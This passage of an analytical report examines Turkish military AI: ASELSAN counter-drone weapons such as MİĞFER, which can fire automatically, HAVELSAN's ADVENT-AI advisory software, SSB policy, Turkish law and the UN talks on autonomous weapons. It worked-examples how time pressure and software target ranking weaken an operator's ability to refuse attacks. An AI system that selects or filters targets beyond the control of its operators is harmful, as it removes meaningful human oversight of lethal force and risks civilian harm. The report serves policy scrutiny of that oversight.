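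Türkiye also owns a Russian S-400 system, which can intercept some ballistic missiles. Sources disagree on whether HAKİM can use it. Turkish Minute reported in December 2024 that a brochure showed the S-400 integrated into HAKİM. In July 2025 the analyst Yurtsever wrote that the two were not integrated, and Kasapoğlu also expects the S-400 to remain outside Steel Dome. The brochure is weaker evidence because a diagram may show a planned connection.

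### Twenty drones and one operator

Small drones leave defenders less time than NATO had, and they can arrive in groups. If a radar detected 20 drones flying at 150 km/h when they were 5 km from a fuel depot, they would reach it in two minutes.

With a human in the loop, each approval takes 10 seconds, so the operator can approve fire on only 12 of the 20 drones before they arrive. The other eight reach the depot even if its gun never misses. Even 12 is optimistic, because the last approval comes just as the drones arrive. The software also affects the result, because its ranking determines which 12 the operator sees.

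With a human on the loop, the gun starts without approval and fires at one drone every 5 seconds, getting through all 20 in 100 seconds. It fires the first shot before the operator has finished looking at the first picture. An operator who started with the last drone in the queue and worked back towards the first could check about six before the gun reached them.

If one of the 20 is a friendly drone returning to base, a system with a human in the loop will shoot it only if the operator approves it by mistake. A system with a human on the loop will shoot it unless the operator intervenes, and the operator has roughly a 30 percent chance of checking it in time. Requiring approval tends to reduce unintended hits but let more attackers through.

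Individual approval would be possible with two operators, who could review all 20 drones in 100 seconds, or with a radar that detected the group at 8.3 km, which would give one operator the necessary 200 seconds. A single approval for the whole group would take only 10 seconds, but it would also cover the friendly drone.

### Weapons that can fire by themselves

ASELSAN showed several weapons for use against small drones at the SAHA fair in May 2026, and Akyol said the company was moving them into production. *Aselsan add new elements to its Steel Dome widening its C-UAS capabilities* (Valpolini, 2026) gives their technical details, and *Aselsan launches advanced electronic warfare and counter-drone systems* (Chomsky, 2026) reports ASELSAN's own descriptions. The KORKUT 100/25 SB, a smaller relative of the older KORKUT guns, had appeared in London the year before, according to *Aselsan Korkut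 100/25 SB C-UAS makes international debut* (Fiorenza and Yaylali, 2025).

| System | How it stops a drone | Reach | Reported automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MİĞFER | Two automatic shotguns | 100 to 150 m | Detects and neutralises drones autonomously |
| EJDERHA AD 210 | Microwaves that burn out circuits | 1 km | "Fully autonomous" |
| GÖKALP | Interceptor drones that ram the target or explode | 1 km or 7 km, depending on the drone | "Fully automatic interception" |
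| KORKUT 100/25 SB | 25 mm shells that burst in the air | Short range | AI-supported detection and automatic tracking |

The clearest account of an operator's role is for MİĞFER, a turret that protects armoured vehicles. Valpolini reports that it can engage targets fully automatically and is often set to do so, because waiting for a person could make it too slow. This reasoning is sound, since a drone flying at 150 km/h covers the last 100 metres in 2.4 seconds. In that mode MİĞFER is an autonomous weapon, though one used against drones. The crew decides when to switch the mode on and can presumably switch it off, but could hardly stop a particular shot. MİĞFER was new at the fair, so "often" probably refers to tests or ASELSAN's expectations rather than long use in the field.

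GÖKALP launches interceptor drones from a pick-up truck or trailer. People have to position it, load the interceptors and switch it on. ASELSAN does not specify in its description whether they also approve each launch. The phrase "fully automatic interception" could cover everything from detection to impact, or only the interceptor's flight after a person has launched it.

Judging by radar range alone, the case for automatic launch is weaker for GÖKALP than for MİĞFER. One version of GÖKALP uses a radar that can detect small drones at 40 km. At 150 km/h, those drones would take 16 minutes to arrive, enough time for an operator to approve 96 launches at 10 seconds each. The trailer's radar reaches 8 to 10 km, which leaves time for 19 to 24 approvals. Hills, buildings and low flight would reduce all these figures, and a large swarm could still overwhelm one operator.

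For EJDERHA, "autonomous" may simply mean self-contained. The earlier AD 200 worked with a separate anti-drone system called İHTAR, while the AD 210 has its own radar and cameras. ASELSAN says these upgrades made EJDERHA "a fully autonomous stand-alone capability". Having its own sensors does not mean that it works without an operator, and ASELSAN does not specify whether someone must approve each burst of microwaves.

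ASELSAN promotes its EJDERHA microwave weapon for use against swarms because the beam can disable several drones at once, while lasers and interceptors have to deal with them one after another. An operator would therefore approve a direction and a moment to fire rather than individual targets, and any friendly drone in the beam would also be at risk.

The KORKUT 100/25 SB has a remotely operated turret, which implies an operator in or near the vehicle. Akyol says it has AI-powered "engagement capabilities" as well as detection. The software may only aim the gun for a person to fire, or it may also fire the gun itself.

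### Advice on warships

HAVELSAN's ADVENT-AI adds AI to ADVENT, a combat management system, the software a warship's crew uses to see contacts and direct weapons. HAVELSAN and the Turkish navy's research centre presented the first phase of ADVENT-AI in May 2026. It ranks information and recommends actions under human supervision, and the operator makes the final decision, according to SDArabia's *HAVELSAN unveiled ADVENT-AI at SAHA Expo* (2026). Nine countries use ADVENT, so updates could bring the new functions to many ships.

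One function flags unusual ship tracks. Software of this kind usually learns normal traffic patterns and scores each ship by how far it departs from them. A tanker that stops outside a harbour at night might score highly whether it is laying mines or has a broken engine, so the operator has to find out why it stopped.

The usefulness of such advice depends on how often it raises false alarms. In a hypothetical case, a ship's crew tracks 2,000 vessels in a day, one of which is hostile. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless vessels, the crew gets about 20 false alarms and at most one real warning. After a week, the crew may begin to ignore the warnings. HAVELSAN's announcements of ADVENT-AI give no error rates, so they do not show whether it would do better or worse than this.

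ADVENT-AI also classifies vessels in camera images, including when an enemy is jamming other sensors, and predicts how effective naval gunfire will be. HAVELSAN planned to demonstrate both functions at the fair (HAVELSAN, 2026). The prediction could help an officer decide whether to fire now or wait until the ship is closer. SDArabia describes the models behind the prediction as still in development. HAVELSAN is also testing some AI modules on uncrewed vessels, where the final decision depends on a radio link to the operator.

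HAVELSAN's language model, MAIN, answers crews' questions about ADVENT and guides them through maintenance. In August 2025, HAVELSAN reported that it had completed laboratory tests and was integrating MAIN into various systems (HAVELSAN, 2025). It also plans for MAIN to give commanders recommendations in real time. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false answers, and a commander under attack has much less time to check them than a technician who can compare a repair instruction with the manual.

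### Surveillance

Surveillance software carries out the first steps of the chain and may not be connected to a weapon. HAVELSAN's EYEMINER uses AI to analyse video and other sensor data. In its 2026 fair programme, HAVELSAN listed EYEMINER beside database and office-process software, so some of EYEMINER's uses may well be civilian. HAVELSAN listed MATRA, which shows users activity at sea, among its command and control products, but did not mention AI in its one-line description.

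ASELSAN also builds recognition software into cameras. Its ASELFLIR 600, a camera for drones that stay at high altitude for long periods, has "AI-powered object recognition", according to Al Defaiya's *ASELSAN Introduces Smart Solutions for Air Superiority at IDEF 2025* (2025). A drone with such a camera could patrol a border and mark people or vehicles for an operator to examine. ASELSAN also sells the camera for precision targeting, so if the software mistook a farmer's pick-up for a military vehicle, the error could lead to an attack.

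## The Defence Industry Agency's AI policy and human control over force

Whether an error of that kind leads to an attack depends partly on what the buyer, SSB, requires. SSB publishes a good deal about how much AI it wants but little about which decisions a person must make. Türkiye does not appear to have published a binding rule on autonomous weapons that specifies those decisions.

### Projects, students and targets

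In its 2024–2028 development plan, Türkiye promises to support research on AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology and hypersonics for military and civilian use. The Defence Industry Agency (SSB) repeats the promise in its 2026 performance programme. The wording is broad enough to cover both self-driving trucks and guns that select their own targets, and it sets no limit on either.

Nine research projects that use AI continue in 2026 under the president's annual programme, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense sector to focus on new tech in 2026* (2025). The newspaper does not name them, so they could concern target recognition, spare parts or something else. SSB has also issued a request for information for ALFA, an exercise on AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems. The exercise's scenarios include drone swarms, urban operations and the protection of undersea infrastructure,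 according to Daily Sabah's *In AI, Türkiye wants to replicate gains achieved in defense industry*. Agencies normally use such requests to learn what companies could offer, without committing to buy anything.

SSB runs an AI thesis programme with the Council of Higher Education, which oversees Turkish universities. Undergraduate and graduate students write theses on AI in the defence industry and can get internships, meetings with companies and help with publishing, according to the Council of Higher Education (2025). The first round, in 2024–2025, drew 421 applications and involved students from 119 universities, according to Sakarya University's *Bitirme Projeleri ve Yapay Zeka Akademik Tez Programı* (2025).

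Haliç University has published a list of more than 50 proposed thesis topics, which may come from the same programme. Most cover practical matters such as predicting equipment failures, reducing noise in headsets and sending official letters to the right department. One topic, much closer to the use of force, describes a fire-control system that could switch a guided munition to a different target in mid-flight as priorities change. An operator's approval of the original target would not cover the new one.

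SSB's two performance indicators for 2026 are the defence and aerospace industry's turnover, with a target of $22.5 billion, and its exports, with a target of $8 billion. For 2028 it forecasts $26 billion in turnover and $11 billion in exports. By 2028, exports would have grown by about 54 percent since 2024, nearly twice as fast as turnover. Neither indicator measures whether operators can stop the weapons. SSB may well set safety requirements in its contracts, but its public targets do not cover them.

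The agency also uses AI in its own offices. A chatbot called BİLGİN answers staff questions about procedures and summarises documents, and the agency is developing a function to help with contracts. These tools could help because the agency has more projects than staff. But if a contract mistakenly left out the requirement for an operator's approval, the omission could still matter long after the contract was signed.

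### From a scenario contest to a research roadmap

SSB looks much further ahead with GHOST, a foresight exercise on the battlefield of the 2050s. It begins with a contest in which entrants describe a future war, pick a problem, threat or opportunity, and propose a solution. Specialists then identify the technologies that the best scenarios depend on at a workshop. SSB feeds their findings into OTAĞ, the Focus Technology Network, in which companies, universities and the armed forces help draw up a research roadmap. OTAĞ, rather than the workshop, decides the final priorities.

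The second GHOST attracted 118 entries, according to SSB's final report, *Geleceğin Harekât Ortamını Şekillendirecek Teknolojiler*, published in June 2026. Referees who could not see the entrants' names chose 11 winners instead of the planned ten because two scenarios tied for seventh place. In January 2026, a team of 180 people, about 40 of them staff, analysed the winning scenarios at Turkish Aerospace. The ideas ranged from a swarm of part-biological robots that protects decision-makers to a paint that stops marine life from growing on ships.

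The analysts listed the technologies in each scenario and counted a connection whenever two appeared together. AI had the most connections. This shows that the participants imagined AI as part of many future systems, but it does not show that any of those systems would work.

ASELSAN, HAVELSAN, Turkish Aerospace, STM and the missile maker ROKETSAN helped run the exercise, supplied referees and submitted about two thirds of the entries. They also had an interest in the results, because they would probably build much of what the exercise recommends. None of the ten scoring criteria dealt with law or human control, although the workshop groups discussed regulation when they assessed risks.

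SSB concludes in the report that AI-supported systems should gradually take over the human burden in decision-making. That could mean that software sorts more of the data before a commander decides, or that it makes the decision itself. The report does not specify whether this includes the decision to fire. One of its technology categories includes both defences that can handle engagements autonomously and algorithms whose decisions people can inspect.

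The report proposes several topics for future OTAĞ work, including explainable AI (software that can show the reasons for its output) and joint decision-making by people and machines. Both could help an operator keep control, provided there is time to read the explanation. The report also proposes work on swarms that operate across air, land and sea. These could make control harder, because one person might have to supervise many more vehicles.

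The report also calls for national ethics review and new regulation of technologies such as interventions in the nervous system, synthetic organisms and cyberattacks that work on people's emotions. Autonomous weapons are not among its examples, though a future review body could consider other technologies. All these recommendations come from a workshop about the 2050s. They are useful evidence of how Turkish engineers, officers and officials think about AI, but they do not bind SSB or describe the weapons it is buying now.

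The first GHOST led SSB to start one OTAĞ on AI and another on quantum technology. The quantum OTAĞ opened on 25 December 2024 and held its closing meeting exactly a year later. Its final report, which includes a roadmap, followed on 19 June 2026, according to SSB's *Quantum Focus Technology Network (OTAĞ) Final Report Published* (2026). No final report or roadmap from the AI OTAĞ appears to be public, although the GHOST participants expected AI to be useful sooner than quantum technology.

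### Does AI only support the operator?

Before the SAHA fair in May 2026, HAVELSAN wrote of ADVENT-AI, its software for warships, that AI "does not replace the operator; it supports the operator". It made a similar promise about the ground robot BARKAN 3. The promise holds only if the software does no more than advise, and a person approves each attack with enough time and information to recognise and refuse a bad one, because approval without that judgement only adds delay.

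HAVELSAN describes ADVENT-AI as purely advisory. But the company has also reported that its drone swarm carried out an attack without operator intervention, and ASELSAN's MİĞFER turret can fire at drones automatically. The assurance therefore cannot be true of Turkish military AI in general.

Even software that only advises can influence who comes under attack. HAVELSAN says ADVENT-AI helps to filter critical information and reduces the operator's workload. Suppose a warship's sensors pick up 60 vessels and the software highlights five. The operator can reject any of the five but will probably not look closely at the other 55, so a hostile boat among them may get close unnoticed. The operator is also more likely to check a fishing boat if the software labels it "unidentified, approaching fast" rather than "hostile", which is already a conclusion.

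It is clear for only a few systems whether a person approves each attack. HAVELSAN said that an operator controlled the engagement in the October 2026 test with a boat and a drone. ASELSAN has not said whether anyone approves each launch of GÖKALP's interceptor drones. Approval also has to cover the target the weapon finally hits, which would be a problem for a munition that can change targets in flight.

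Outsiders have the most difficulty checking whether the operator can realistically refuse an attack. Suppose the software proposes 100 attacks, five of them mistaken. An operator with a minute for each, a clear picture and a second sensor might refuse four of the five. With three seconds and little more than the software's label, the same operator might refuse only one. If the operator refuses nothing else, the approval rate is 96 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. The rates are close, but the hurried operator approves four mistaken attacks instead of one.

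Trial organisers could measure this by planting false targets and counting how many the operators refuse. Neither ASELSAN nor HAVELSAN appears to have published such a trial.

The military case for faster reaction is strong in some situations. In the earlier example of 20 drones approaching a fuel depot, a single operator could approve fire on only 12 before they arrived. If the weapon must wait for approval, the people it is meant to protect could die. Jamming can also cut off the operator, and an enemy with automated weapons will not wait for a human decision. People also make mistakes, particularly when they are tired or under fire, and good software might make fewer.

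This case is most convincing for weapons that protect a vehicle or a base against drones and missiles, because there is very little time and nobody is aboard the target. It is weaker for a boat sent to attack a ship or a robot sent to attack people, because the attacker can often choose when to strike and may be able to wait. However, jamming remains a difficulty when attacking a moving target.

The argument that software makes fewer mistakes than people depends on test results. It also has to account for shared faults, since an error in recognition software could lead every vehicle that uses it to make the same mistake on the same day, while a gunner's misjudgement affects only one gun.

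### Turkish law

The United States has a public directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase is vague, but outsiders can hold the military to it. Türkiye does not appear to have published an equivalent. Much of Turkish procurement is secret, so the armed forces may have internal rules that they have not made public.

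The general law of war still binds Türkiye, including the Geneva Conventions and customary rules such as the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. But Türkiye has not joined the first Additional Protocol of 1977, which requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it.

Civilian AI policy is unlikely to fill the gap. According to MİT, the national intelligence agency, members of parliament have submitted an AI bill. Its stated aims do not mention weapons and cover the safe, ethical and fair use of AI, the protection of personal data and privacy, and a framework for developing and using AI systems. The Industry and Technology Ministry has also been revising the national AI strategy. In May 2026, the strategy's expected priorities were computing power, digital transformation and a stronger domestic AI industry, according to Daily Sabah.

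A research commission in parliament has also reported on AI. TMMOB (2026), the union of Turkish engineers' and architects' chambers, objects that the commission looked at AI mainly in terms of economic growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency, and did not fully assess the risks in several areas, including peace and public oversight. The criticism concerns AI in general rather than weapons.

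### Türkiye in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members, including Türkiye, decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Türkiye abstained, while most of its NATO allies voted in favour. It appears to have abstained again on the follow-up resolutions of 2024 and 2025.

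Türkiye has broadly favoured the Geneva talks over a separate process in New York, and has been wary of a new treaty while governments disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon. A reasonable argument for this position is that the main military powers take part in Geneva, and a treaty they ignored might change little on the battlefield. Existing humanitarian law also applies to these weapons, however governments define them.

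Campaigners for a treaty, such as the coalition Stop Killer Robots, reply that consensus gives a veto to the countries that most want such weapons. They argue that existing law does not settle how much control a person must keep. Governments can also agree on a definition during negotiations, so the lack of one is a weak reason to delay them. Türkiye may also be cautious because a strict treaty could restrict some of the products its companies want to export.

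Türkiye has accepted some non-binding commitments. In 2021 Türkiye and the other NATO members agreed on principles for the military use of AI, including clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023 is also non-binding.

On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Decisions need consensus, so Türkiye did not block this one. That is weak evidence of support, since a government may accept talks and still try to soften or delay the result.

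The wording of the rules could determine which Turkish products comply. If the rules require a person to approve each target, the operator-controlled gun on Qatar's ULAQ boat should be acceptable. TUFAN would not be if it finds and attacks a ship on its own, as a supplier listing describes. MİĞFER's automatic mode would also break such a rule unless the drafters exempted defence against drones and missiles. If the rules require only "appropriate" human judgement, governments could argue that all three systems comply.
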